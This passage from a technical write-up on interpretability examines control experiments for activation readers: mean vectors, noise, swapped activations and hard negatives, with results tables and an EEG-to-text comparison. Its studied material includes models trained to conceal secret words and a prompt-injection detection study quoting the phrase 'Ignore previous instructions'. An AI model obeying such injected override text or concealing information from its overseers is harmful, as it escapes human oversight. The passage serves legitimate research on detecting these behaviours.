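If a reader scores 72 percent with real activations, 60 percent with the mean vector and 35 percent with no injection, real activations add 37 points over no injection. Only 12 of those points depend on the particular text. The other 25 come from injecting any typical activation.

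The result also depends on which texts go into the average. If 70 percent of the reviews are positive, and sentiment shows up as +3 or −3 along some direction, the mean vector sits at +1.2 along that direction and itself indicates a positive review. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) avoids this in an experiment that replaced activations inside a single model. The researchers averaged 200 trials, 50 from each of the four possible outcomes, and kept them separate from the test trials. They also warn against treating the mean as a neutral state. Averaging activations for right and wrong answers does not produce an activation for medium confidence, just as averaging the word embeddings of "brilliant" and "terrible" does not produce "mediocre". A reader's output for the mean vector is therefore a default that may be strange.

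### An adapter that owes most of its gain to a constant

Pepper and colleagues studied a reader whose default is unusually easy to inspect. They froze the language model and trained only an adapter f, which converts a vector h. The converted vector replaces the embedding of a placeholder in the prompt. The prompt is a question about what the placeholder means, and the model completes a reply that begins "The meaning of [placeholder] is".

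The main comparison used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into thousands of separate directions. Each feature had a short, automatically written label. The loss is the average negative log probability of the label's tokens, so lower is better. The table gives the best size for each low-rank design, in which the adapter can adjust a limited number of directions individually.

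| Adapter | f(h) | Trained numbers | Loss on new features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | h | 0 | 4.834 |
| Scale only | αh | 1 | 4.543 |
| Scalar affine | αh + b | 4,097 | 1.787 |
| Scalar affine plus low-rank | αh + UVᵀh + b | 528,000 | 1.619 |
| Low-rank only | UVᵀh + b | 2.1 million | 1.642 |
| Full-rank affine | Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

The bias vector b is the same for every feature. Adding it lowered the loss by 2.76, about 85 percent of the best adapter's total improvement of 3.22. If the loss uses natural logarithms, this raised the probability of a typical label token from about 1 percent to 17 percent. The full-rank adapter had enough parameters to memorize its training examples, and its loss was 0.64 on those and 1.743 on new ones.

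Since f(0) = b, an adapter given a zero vector passes only its bias to the language model, so this test shows what the bias does by itself. The outputs were fluent and resembled the labels in the training data. The adapter for the features in the table produced "references to specific locations and their characteristics". Another, trained on features from the company Goodfire, produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives". Adapters trained on Wikipedia topics gave much more specific descriptions. The one for Llama 3.1 8B described the composer of the opera *Eugene Onegin*, and those for two Qwen models described a psychedelic rock band of the 1960s and the 1976 Ebola outbreak in Zaire. A detailed description is therefore not evidence that a reader has used its vector.

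The 85 percent is what the bias adds to a reader that already has the vector, so it does not show that the activation contributes only the other 15 percent. All twelve adapters that Pepper and colleagues compared receive the vector. None of them is a constant, f(h) = b, which would show how far the loss can fall without the vector. Much of the loss also concerns form. For example, every label ends with a closing quotation mark and an end-of-turn marker, and a constant can make those tokens likely whatever the feature is.

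A test of content gives a very different result. Pepper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B requests such as "Tell me about factorials", copied the activation at layer 19 and subtracted the average over all topics. They then used the reader's description to search an index of about 50,000 Wikipedia topics. With a full-rank adapter, the correct topic ranked first for 82.9 percent of held-out topics, compared with 0.04 percent without a trained adapter. A reader that ignored its vector would write the same description every time, so it would always retrieve the same topic and be right for one topic in 50,000.

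The scalar affine adapter reached 79.4 percent with six tries per topic, at different injection scales, while the untrained reader reached 1.3 percent with the same number of tries. In αh + b, the bias b is the same for every topic and α only changes the vector's length, so any information that distinguishes topics must come from h. The scaled vector alone names few topics, and the bias alone could name at most six. Because the result depends on both together, it can't be meaningfully split into a percentage for each. The request names or describes the topic, so this test shows that the adapted reader uses the example's content but leaves open whether it uses privileged information.

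Subtracting the average makes the topic vectors average to about zero, so the mean output of a scalar affine adapter is close to its bias, b. For this dataset, giving the adapter a zero vector is therefore almost the same test as giving the language model the mean of the vectors it normally receives from the adapter.

Pepper and colleagues also trained an adapter on labels written entirely in capitals, to separate form from content. Its descriptions were nearly as accurate as a normal adapter's. Texts written to match them activated the right feature 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 61.8 percent for the normal adapter. How often the descriptions came out in capitals depended on the injection scale, which suggests that the format comes from the bias and the content from the vector.

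Default descriptions as specific as "an opera composer" matter most when a test allows many tries. Pepper and colleagues also used questions with an unstated middle step, such as where the author of *The Republic* was born. Llama answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The trained adapter's descriptions named the middle step for 455 of 500 questions, against 282 for the untrained reader. A question counted as solved if any of 6,400 descriptions (10 samples at each of 32 layers and 20 token positions) contained the name. An adapter that tends to write about famous people will name some of the right ones by chance in that many tries. Collecting 6,400 descriptions of a zero vector would show how many of the 455 could have arisen that way.

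### A ceiling of one in twenty

For some tasks, a researcher can calculate the best possible score with an empty input before running the experiment. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* does this for the secret-word task. The experiment combined the 20 target models with 100 target-model prompts and three oracle questions, giving 6,000 samples. Without activations, the oracle receives only a layer number, ten placeholders and one of the three questions, and this input is the same for all 20 words.

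Let p(w | q) be the probability that the oracle answers question q with the word w when it has no activations. Each word is the right answer equally often, so the expected accuracy is

(1/20) · Σ_w p(w | q) ≤ 1/20

The sum over the 20 words cannot exceed 1, because it adds the probabilities of different answers to one question. The ceiling of 5 percent therefore holds whether the oracle always gives the same answer, samples at random or takes a majority vote over many samples. It also holds for every empty input, including a mean vector. All four oracles in the study exceeded it with every method of answering, with accuracies from 17 to 65 percent.

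The 5 percent figure is a ceiling, so the true score without activations may be lower. An oracle that always answered "secret", for example, would score zero. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B was right 21.7 percent of the time in free text, so the control gap, the amount its activations contributed, is at least 16.7 percentage points.

The argument applies only to the average over all the words. The Qwen3-8B oracle was right 83 percent of the time for "moon" and 12 percent for "rock". A reader that always answered "moon" would score 100 percent on the "moon" target model, so the "moon" result alone proves nothing. The ceiling also assumes one guess per sample, and it rises to k in 20 with k different guesses.

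A mean vector can undermine the argument if a researcher averages activations from only one target model. The "moon" model, for example, was trained to hide that word, and the average of its activations may keep the word because they have it in common. Only an average across all 20 target models is an empty input here.

The same study includes a check with real activations. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was at chance for activations from before layer 28 of 64, even though the oracle's training had included activations from layer 16. Receiving a real activation of a familiar kind therefore did not raise accuracy by itself. This check used only 100 answers per layer, so it could have missed a small effect.

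### The zero point of the reconstruction score

Natural language autoencoders are scored by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which, as defined earlier, is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the mean vector. This use of the mean vector is easy to mistake for an input control.

In the example with lengths 9 and 3, returning the mean gives a squared error of 3² = 9. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale all activations to length 1, which reduces the error to 9 ÷ 90 = 0.1. An FVE of 0.7 then corresponds to an average squared error of 0.03. Cosine similarity would be misleading here without a baseline, because the mean vector has a cosine of 0.95 with every activation but an FVE of 0.

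Among constant answers, the mean has the smallest squared error. Perfectly reconstructing the wrong activation gives a squared error of |d₁ − d₂|² = 18 at the original lengths, twice that of the mean, so the FVE is −1. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which also examines these autoencoders, uses such mismatched pairs to set its zero point. This chance level is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from other examples, which would be 0.9 for perfect reconstructions in the example above.

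A positive FVE on new texts does show that the descriptions depend on the activations. Suppose they did not, and let r be the reconstruction. Then r is independent of h, and the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of |h − r|² = average of |h − m|² + average of |r − m|²

The first part is the error of the mean vector and the second cannot be negative, so the FVE could not be above 0. The values of 0.6 to 0.8 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report are therefore evidence of use in the weakest sense defined earlier.

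The zero point is still a baseline for the reconstructor. It replaces the reconstructor's output with a constant and leaves the verbalizer's input unchanged, so it doesn't show what the verbalizer would write from an empty vector. The verbalizer could add a stock remark about formal tone to every description without lowering the score, because the reconstructor can learn to ignore it.

To test how much the score depends on true claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to verify any one claim. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims, so naming the wrong king from the right dynasty can help the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating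 them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the information lies in their meaning rather than in a hidden code. A higher FVE doesn't guarantee a more informative reader. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of what its descriptions revealed.

To run an input control on the verbalizer, a researcher would inject the mean vector, collect many descriptions, and compare their claims with those in descriptions of real activations. Claims that appear equally often in both sets are defaults. Because the verbalizer rescales every vector, the mean vector would have the same strength as a real activation when injected.

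## Giving the reader a random vector

A researcher can also replace the activation with noise. This tests whether a reader depends on the content of a real activation or only on getting a vector of about the right size. Noise differs between runs, and a single random vector can give a misleading score, so a researcher should average over many. Because noise has no connection to the example, the 5 percent ceiling on the secret-word task also applies here.

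### Four kinds of noise

Let d be the number of entries in an activation, which is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Control | How to make it | What it shares with real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Draw each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | The number of entries |
| Rescaled noise | Stretch or shrink Gaussian noise to the length of a real activation | Length |
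| Covariance-matched noise | Draw from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations | The average, and how entries vary together |
| Permuted activation | Put the entries of a real activation in random order | Length, and the exact set of values |

Gaussian noise with d entries has a length of about √d, or 64 for Llama, regardless of how long the model's activations are. In the Pythia experiment described earlier, the receiving model's activations have 1,024 entries and a length of about 68.7, but Gaussian noise would have a length of only about 32. Most experiments therefore rescale the noise. Karvonen and colleagues' injection rule already rescales every vector, so plain and rescaled noise are the same control for Activation Oracles.

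Matching the covariance takes more data, because the covariance matrix for 4,096 entries contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) estimated the mean and covariance of a smaller model's activations from 32,000 examples. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoided estimating either by pairing real activations at random and averaging 30 of the differences. The result inherits the covariance of real activations, while their shared mean cancels out.

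Permuting an activation keeps all its values but moves them to entries that the reader's weights treat differently. If a few values are very large, they end up in the wrong entries, which may disrupt the reader more than ordinary noise. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) describes a version that also flips signs at random, but applies it to a network's training updates, not to activations.

### How unlike an activation noise is

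Take a random direction u of length 1. Its squared entries add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. Rotating the axes does not change the distribution of u, so the same average holds for its component along any fixed direction. The cosine between the noise and that direction therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

1/√d = 1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

About 95 percent of random vectors have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03 with any direction chosen in advance, such as the mean vector or a direction for sentiment. In the earlier example, where the mean vector has length 9 and activations have length 9.5, every activation has a component of 9 along the mean. A random vector of length 9.5 typically has a component of about 0.15, so it lacks the large component that all activations share.

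Real activations resemble one another much more than random vectors do. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations* measured an average cosine of about 0.42 between pairs of GPT-2 activations, even after subtracting a learned central vector. Cosines between random vectors of the same size (768 entries) have a standard deviation of only 0.036.

Covariance-matched noise resembles real activations much more closely. In the example, it would have a cosine of about 0.9 with any real activation, the same as between activations from two unrelated texts. But a normal distribution fills in the gaps between clusters. If half of the reviews sit at +3 along a sentiment direction and half at −3, about a quarter of the matched noise would fall between −1 and +1, where there are no reviews.

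The result depends on the kind of random vector used. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added vectors to middle-layer activations across about 2 million tokens and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions. Random vectors matched to the covariance of real activations had a larger effect than plain random vectors of the same length, and nearly the same effect as differences between real activations.

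### A gap that comes from damage

Plain noise can disrupt the reader, so a real activation may score higher only because it does less harm. Adding a run with no injection separates the two effects:

score(real) − score(random) = [score(real) − score(none)] + [score(none) − score(random)]

The first bracket is the benefit of the real vector and the second is the harm done by the random one, so the total can be positive even when the benefit is negative.

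This happened in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. A 160-million-parameter model processed a passage and a question that required several steps of reasoning. A trained linear map translated its activations into the format of a 410-million-parameter model, and the software inserted the translated activations into the larger model as it processed the same prompt. The translation was good by the usual measure, with a cosine of about 0.97 between translated and native activations. An answer counted as right if it contained the correct word or phrase.

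| What the larger model received | Right answers (%) | Difference from no injection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 8.84 | – |
| A small translated vector, added | 9.26 | +0.42 |
| Partial blend of native and translated activations | 4.88 | −3.96 |
| Translated activations, replacing its own | 0.25 | −8.59 |
| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.76 | −8.08 |
| Translated activations from another question | 0.52 | −8.62 |
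| Zero vectors | 0.25 | −8.59 |
| Random vectors of normal length | 0.00 | −8.84 |

Both injections made the larger model do worse than it did with no injection, by 8.08 points for the rescaled translations and 8.84 points for the random vectors. The translations beat the random vectors by 0.76 points, or 9 right answers against none in 1,188 attempts. Without the no-injection comparison, that gap would suggest that the larger model got something useful from the translations.

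The added vectors showed no clear harm or benefit, with a 95 percent confidence interval for their effect of −0.42 to +1.26 points. The vectors were also very weak. The paper argues, from the result with another question's activations, that the little remaining signal comes from matching the vector to the question. The evidence for this is thin, because every full replacement scored within a point of zero.

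The experiment moves activations between models to help with a task, and neither model describes an activation in words. The larger model was not trained to use injected vectors and answered few questions correctly even without them. Replacement also overwrote what the model had computed from the prompt. A reader usually receives vectors only at its placeholders, which leaves the question intact, so noise should do less damage. The experiment shows that a random control can do serious harm, but the size of that harm won't generalize to readers.

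*CALR* (2026), which studies models that reason in vectors instead of written steps, distinguishes changing the content of a model's input from disrupting the channel itself. Giving the model another problem's vectors, or the same vectors for every problem, changes the content. The paper counts random vectors of matching length as disrupting the channel, along with deleting the vectors. A researcher can check for such disruption in a reader by injecting noise and asking something that doesn't depend on the activation, such as a simple sum. If the reader now gets the sum wrong, its poor score on the main task is only weak evidence that it had been using real activations.

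### Noise with little effect

A random vector can instead have too little effect when the reader adds it to the placeholder's own vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86 to 94 percent of a random change to an activation falls in directions that do not affect the model's output. The rest has scattered effects that tend to cancel. If the noise barely affects the reader's output, the random control is nearly the same as injecting nothing.

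Equal length therefore does not guarantee an equal effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated activations toward different directions while keeping their length fixed. At every angle, rotating toward a direction for gender or wealth typically changed the later layers more than rotating toward a random one. By one measure, the most sensitive direction they tried had about 70 times the effect of the least sensitive. But a random vector can also have the larger effect. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a random vector shifted next-token probabilities more than an anger vector of the same length, although it did not noticeably change what the model wrote.

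In concept-injection experiments, researchers add a direction for a concept, such as "dog", to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. As a control, they add random directions of equal strength, which tests whether a disturbance of that size is enough for the model to report one. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models which of ten tokens, if any, had been altered. Gemma 3 12B located 84 percent of the concept vectors and none of the random ones in 180,000 trials. The comparison favors the concepts, because the researchers chose the layer, the strength and the 300 concepts that worked best but did not select among the random directions. Still, a difference this large is unlikely to come from selection alone.

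Other models do react to random vectors. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that also processes images, reported an injected thought in 30 percent of trials that injected a concept and 21 percent of trials that injected a random direction.

Noise may leave a trace in a model's activations even when the model doesn't report it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added strong random vectors to one of nine sentences in networks with random, untrained weights. A probe reading the activation at a later token identified the altered sentence 31.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.5 percent when they added nothing.

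### Testing on noise and training on noise

All of these controls introduce noise into a finished model. For a reader, this means training it on real activations and replacing them with noise only at test time. A drop in its score could then mean either that the reader depended on the vectors or that the noise disrupted it.

To avoid that ambiguity, a researcher can follow the approach Hewitt and colleagues took for probes and train a second reader on the same questions and answers, with noise in place of every activation. If the original reader does better on new examples by more than the chance variation between training runs, the advantage comes from the activations. The noise should be fresh each time, because with one fixed vector per training example, the second reader could memorize which vector goes with which answer. This test requires another training run.

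### The precedent in brain decoding

Researchers who try to turn brain recordings into text have run both kinds of test. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In a common design, a person's EEG is recorded while they read a sentence, a trained encoder converts the recording into vectors, and a pretrained language model is used to reconstruct the sentence from them. As with activation readers, the language model can produce fluent text whatever the vectors contain.

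Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested an EEG-to-text system with BART, Pegasus and T5 as its language model. They trained each version on either EEG or random numbers, then tested it on both. They ran every test with and without teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier words when it predicts the next one. If the true sentence contains "the United States", a model with teacher forcing gets "the United" before it predicts "States", even if its own previous words were about something else. Teacher forcing is normal in training, but someone using a brain decoder doesn't have the correct words to give it.

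The table gives their BLEU-1 scores on one combination of reading tasks. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of the model's words that also occur in the true sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | BART | Pegasus | T5 | BART, teacher forcing | Pegasus, teacher forcing | T5, teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 8.47 | 16.64 | 39.31 | 38.18 | 43.50 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 8.58 | 15.42 | 39.34 | 38.30 | 43.53 |
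| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 9.12 | 15.95 | 39.67 | 39.10 | 43.47 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 9.06 | 15.54 | 39.69 | 39.17 | 43.63 |

BART and Pegasus did slightly better when both training and testing used noise. Without teacher forcing, the BART system produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" from the recording for a lukewarm film review. When trained and tested on noise, it produced a similar sentence about a man's university education.

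Jo and colleagues report that teacher forcing raised scores at least threefold. For the systems trained and tested on EEG, the BLEU-1 scores above rose by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and scores that also count word pairs rose by a factor of at least 4.4. Activation readers can have the same problem. The loss that Pepper and colleagues report for their adapters scores each token of a label given the correct tokens before it, so the start of a label can reveal the rest.

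Only T5 without teacher forcing shows a hint of real decoding. On a second combination of tasks, the version trained on EEG scored 16.76 on EEG and 15.70 on noise, a drop of 1.06 points. The version trained and tested on noise scored 16.26, only 0.50 points below the EEG score. Without that second version, the EEG's contribution would have looked about twice as large. Even the smaller gap may be due to chance, since Jo and colleagues give no error bars.

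Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, extended the test to eight models, using noise in both training and testing. On the same public recordings, scores with EEG and with noise were statistically indistinguishable. They then made new recordings of two participants silently recalling the same sentences many times over several days. They measured the correlation between the model's output vector and a vector representing the true sentence, instead of word overlap. The eight models scored 9.1 to 17.1 percent with EEG and 1.4 to 6.5 percent with noise.

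This suggests that the earlier recordings were part of the problem, but the comparison is flawed because Zhang and colleagues probably reused the old noise scores instead of running the control again. For all eight models, the noise scores on the new recordings match those on the old recordings to two decimal places, even though the two datasets contain different sentences in different languages.

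In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested trained decoders on EEG and on noise, and measured what percentage of the true sentence's content words each decoder produced. An older system scored 2.04 percent on both. A newer one, GLIM, fell from 1.24 percent on EEG to 0.56 percent on noise, but still wrote fluent sentences. Their own system, SemKey, fell from 2.71 to 0.04 percent and wrote gibberish when given noise.

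Wang and colleagues take the gibberish as proof that SemKey depends strictly on the brain signal, but it could equally mean that SemKey breaks down on unfamiliar input. Their retrieval test is better evidence because it uses only real recordings. It checks whether the generated text is closer to the true sentence than to 23 others. SemKey succeeded 16.2 percent of the time and GLIM 10.7 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for guessing. Both systems also receive a label for the dataset each recording comes from, which may account for part of their advantage over guessing. GLIM's result is still a reason not to judge a reader by how its text looks on noise, since a system can write fluently from noise and still use a real signal when it has one.

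## Giving the reader another example's activation

A reader may do badly on noise just because it was never trained on similar inputs. Injecting a real activation from a different example largely avoids this problem. The swapped activation has a normal length, contains the component that all activations share, and comes from a layer the reader was trained on. The swap breaks only the match between the vector and the question's right answer, so a fall in the score is much better evidence than a fall under noise that the reader had been using the vector's content.

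The example that supplies the activation is called the donor. What a swap tests depends on how similar the donor is to the original example.

| Donor | What stays the same | What the reader must use for its output to change |
|---|---|---|
| A random other example | The layer and the kind of input | Something about the text, perhaps only its topic |
| A near-identical text, called a hard negative | The topic and most of the words | Details of the text |
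| Another token position | The text and the target model | Something that differs between positions |
| Another target model | The text and the position | Something about the target model |

### What a shuffle leaves unchanged

The simplest version shuffles the activations among all the examples in the test set, so the reader still receives every activation once. In the earlier example, where 70 percent of the reviews were positive, the reader answered "yes" to any real activation and "no" to a zero vector. That reader would answer "yes" throughout both the original and shuffled runs and score 70 percent in each, so the 40-point gap that appeared against the zero vector would disappear.

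When every example has the same prompt, the researcher doesn't even have to run the reader again. It would produce the same answers in a different order, so comparing the existing answers with shuffled labels is enough. The expected score is

shuffled accuracy = Σ_a p_a · q_a

Here p_a is how often the reader gives answer a, and q_a is how often a is right. Suppose a reader says "yes" to 80 percent of the positive reviews and 30 percent of the negative ones. If 70 percent of the reviews are positive, its accuracy is 77 percent. It says "yes" 65 percent of the time overall, so its shuffled accuracy is 0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.56. The control gap of 21 points is evidence that the reader depends on its input, but a user gains only 7 points over guessing, because a constant "yes" is right 70 percent of the time.

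The size of the gap also depends on how the researcher picks donors. Suppose a reader is right 80 percent of the time on a balanced yes/no task, whether the correct answer is yes or no. With random donors, its score falls to 50 percent, because half of them have the same answer as the original example. If the researcher uses only donors with the opposite answer, it falls to 20 percent. The same reader therefore shows a gap of 30 points with random donors and 60 with opposite-answer donors.

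### Scoring the donor's answer

A low score after a swap could still mean the reader produced nonsense. To rule this out, a researcher can score each output twice, once against the original example's answer and once against the donor's. A reader that uses its input should give the donor's answer.

Suppose the original text is about Paris, the donor text is about Cairo, and the question is "Which river does this city stand on?" If the reader outputs "the Nile" when given the Cairo activation, the vector determined the answer. If it outputs "the Seine", the answer must have come from somewhere other than the vector. The wording of the question might reveal it, for example by specifying a French river. An output of "the Thames" could be a default, or the result of a conflict between the question and the vector. Since a default can match the donor by chance, the researcher should also count how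 often the output matches a third example not used in the run.

Scoring the reader's output against the donor's answer adds information only if the prompts differ between examples. If the prompts are identical, a swapped run is the same as the donor's own run, so the reader gives the donor's answer exactly as often as it answered correctly without the swap. The check is most useful when each example has its own question, because the question may contain clues to the answer.

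*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* scores both sides of a swap. It presents Concept Lens, a tool that ranks candidate phrases rather than writing free text. The tool derives a vector for each candidate and scores the candidate by how closely the vector's direction matches that of the target model's activation. The test prompts have an unstated middle step. One asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model has to get from the description to "black hole" and then to "event horizon". Each prompt has a partner that asks for the same relation but needs a different middle concept.

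For the swap, the researchers merged the candidates for both prompts into one list of at most 50. They kept the list and the candidates' vectors fixed and changed only the activation.

| Target model | Pairs | Right concept in the top 10, own activation (%) | Right concept in the top 10, partner's activation (%) | Own concept above the partner's, own activation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 204 | 71.1 | 1.0 | 98.3 |
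| Gemma 3 12B | 131 | 88.2 | 5.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 124 | 65.3 | 10.9 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 98 | 73.5 | 7.7 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 204 | 61.0 | 4.2 | 94.9 |

With the partner's activation, the original concept reached the top ten less often than the 20 percent expected from a random ordering of 50 candidates, probably because the partner's candidates took the top places. The last column is also the donor score, because Concept Lens ranks a fixed list using only the activation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the donor's concept therefore ranks higher after a swap 98.3 percent of the time.

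The ranking clearly depends on the activation, but it separates two concepts much better than it finds the right one. Even with the matching activation, the right concept came first in only 5 to 13 percent of cases. The test also covers only favorable examples. It uses the 98 to 204 of the benchmark's 1,200 pairs for which the ordinary search had already proposed both concepts, and the researchers chose a layer where preliminary readings were clear.

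### Near-identical texts

A random donor usually differs from the original in topic, so a reader that detects only the topic can pass the test. Hard negatives prevent this. Lek and colleagues built theirs from 12 text-classification datasets. For each text, they looked for another that shared many of its words, then wrote one question with a different answer for each text. The question could concern a fact, a point of grammar or an evaluation, and the two answers served as the options. This gave 658 pairs.

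A separate language model, the judge, received the question and one explanation, and chose between the options. Lek and colleagues recorded the probability it gave the right option, and asked each question with the options in both orders in case the judge favored one position. They swapped the explanations rather than the activations, which is equivalent for a natural language autoencoder because the verbalizer's prompt never changes.

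The score described earlier, which compares the two explanations of a pair, roughly doubled during reinforcement learning. A run with no explanation splits it into two parts:

separation = gain from the matching explanation + penalty from the partner's explanation

Without an explanation, the judge was at chance on every pair, giving the right answer a probability of 0.5. The matching explanation typically raised this to 0.60–0.67 at the start of training and to 0.68–0.82 later, as the gain grew from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49 nats (units of the natural logarithm). The partner's explanation typically lowered it to 0.22–0.32 at first and to 0.08–0.20 later, as the penalty grew from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86 nats.

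Most of the separation therefore comes from the penalty, at least partly because of the logarithm. A probability can rise from 0.5 only to 1, so the average gain can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the penalty has no upper limit. If every explanation made the judge 80 percent sure of the answer for its own text, the gain would be ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and the penalty ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. The larger penalty doesn't by itself show that the partner's explanations mislead the judge more than the matching ones help it. With only two options, a lower probability for the original's answer also means a higher one for the donor's, so a reader that uses its input should produce a penalty.

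### Passing the test with false details

Many statements in the same explanations were false or unsupported. Lek and colleagues gave a judge the source text and the explanation. The judge split the explanation into single claims and marked each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It had to quote the source for the first two verdicts. Predictions about later text and statements about the model's hidden computation didn't count. The table shows the results for the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, next to two measures of how much a judge could work out from the explanation alone.

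| Target model | Properties of the text identified (%) | True continuation picked from ten (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) | Share of the explanation's text in such claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

The three autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained had large increases in separation, but their rates were 78 to 84 percent. A reader can therefore pass a hard-negative test even when most of its specific claims have no basis in the text.

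One of their examples helps explain how. The source reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation gave the person's real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader would still learn that the text gives someone's real name. If the partner text gave a birthplace instead, that would be enough to choose the right option. A swap test checks only whether the output favors one answer over another, so errors in the rest of the output don't affect the result.

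The two measures can also change independently. Lek and colleagues trained a variant called Flow-NLA, which rewards an explanation for helping the reconstructor remove noise from a copy of the activation. Its separation was about the same as the ordinary autoencoder's on one model and slightly lower on the other two. But a smaller share of its claims were unsupported or contradicted on all three models: 72 versus 84 percent for Qwen, 61 versus 78 for Gemma, and 73 versus 81 for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland.

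These percentages depend on what counts as an error. An unsupported claim may be a reasonable guess about the kind of document a sentence comes from. Many classification texts are short, so the verbalizer has more to guess, whereas Lek and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on documents of at least 128 tokens. The judging was also fully automatic.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the problem in their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, using ordinary long-form text. A smaller Claude model extracted the checkable claims from each explanation, judged whether they were true and sorted them by specificity. The results confirmed that themes are more reliable than names and quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the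 passage did not mention.

The two studies disagree about how training affects false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved, by up to 11 percentage points on their measures. The studies used different target models and different judges. Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts, which could increase even if false claims did not. Both results give reason to doubt that more training of this kind will remove the false details.

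### Another position in the same text

Swapping token positions keeps the text and the target model fixed. It tests whether a description is specific to the token it is supposed to describe or would fit any token in the text.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* makes this kind of comparison within messages that contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in data the model is supposed to process. The researchers generated an explanation at every token, and a judge that saw only the explanation decided whether it described an embedded instruction. Across four target models, the judge flagged 22 to 34 percent of positions inside the attacker's text and 0.4 to 1.7 percent of positions elsewhere in the same message.

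The verbalizers' output clearly depends on the position, but the nearby words also differ, and a verbalizer may satisfy the judge just by repeating them. On all four models, the difference was larger for attacks containing the sentence "Ignore previous instructions" than for attacks that only added a new task. Explanations that explicitly called the text an attack, or described one instruction overriding another, occurred at only 5 to 181 of roughly 110,000 positions per model.

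The judge's question can also spoil the comparison. On a second dataset, explanations satisfied the judge less often in successful attacks than in failed ones. The prompts in that dataset tell the model to guard an access code, so a model that resists the attack is still obeying an instruction in its input, and that was enough for the judge to answer yes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat a claim as more reliable when it recurs at several token positions. They ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims from the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier positions. But a default claim would also recur, because the verbalizer would make it at every position of every text. A researcher therefore needs to check that the claim is absent from descriptions of other texts.

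Their study of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language, includes such a check. They examined five conversations, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively. In each, the explanations mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the verbalizer simply tended to mention Russian, the word would also have appeared in the explanations for the other four conversations.

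In these models, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so prompts that begin with the same system message have identical activations until the user's message starts. Swapping activations between those prompts at these positions replaces a vector with an exact copy, so the gap is zero whether or not the reader uses its input.

### Another model reading the same text

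A reader can pass all of the swaps described so far by recovering the target model's input text, because the text differs between examples or the nearby words differ between positions. Swapping activations between models that have processed the same text prevents the reader from passing this way.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* did this with its models that conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow", with one model for each combination of word and original model. The text at the positions of the chat template and the user's message is the same for all three words. The table shows how often the explanations named a concealed word.

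| Original model | Own word, all positions (%) | Own word, identical text (%) | Either of the other two words, identical text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
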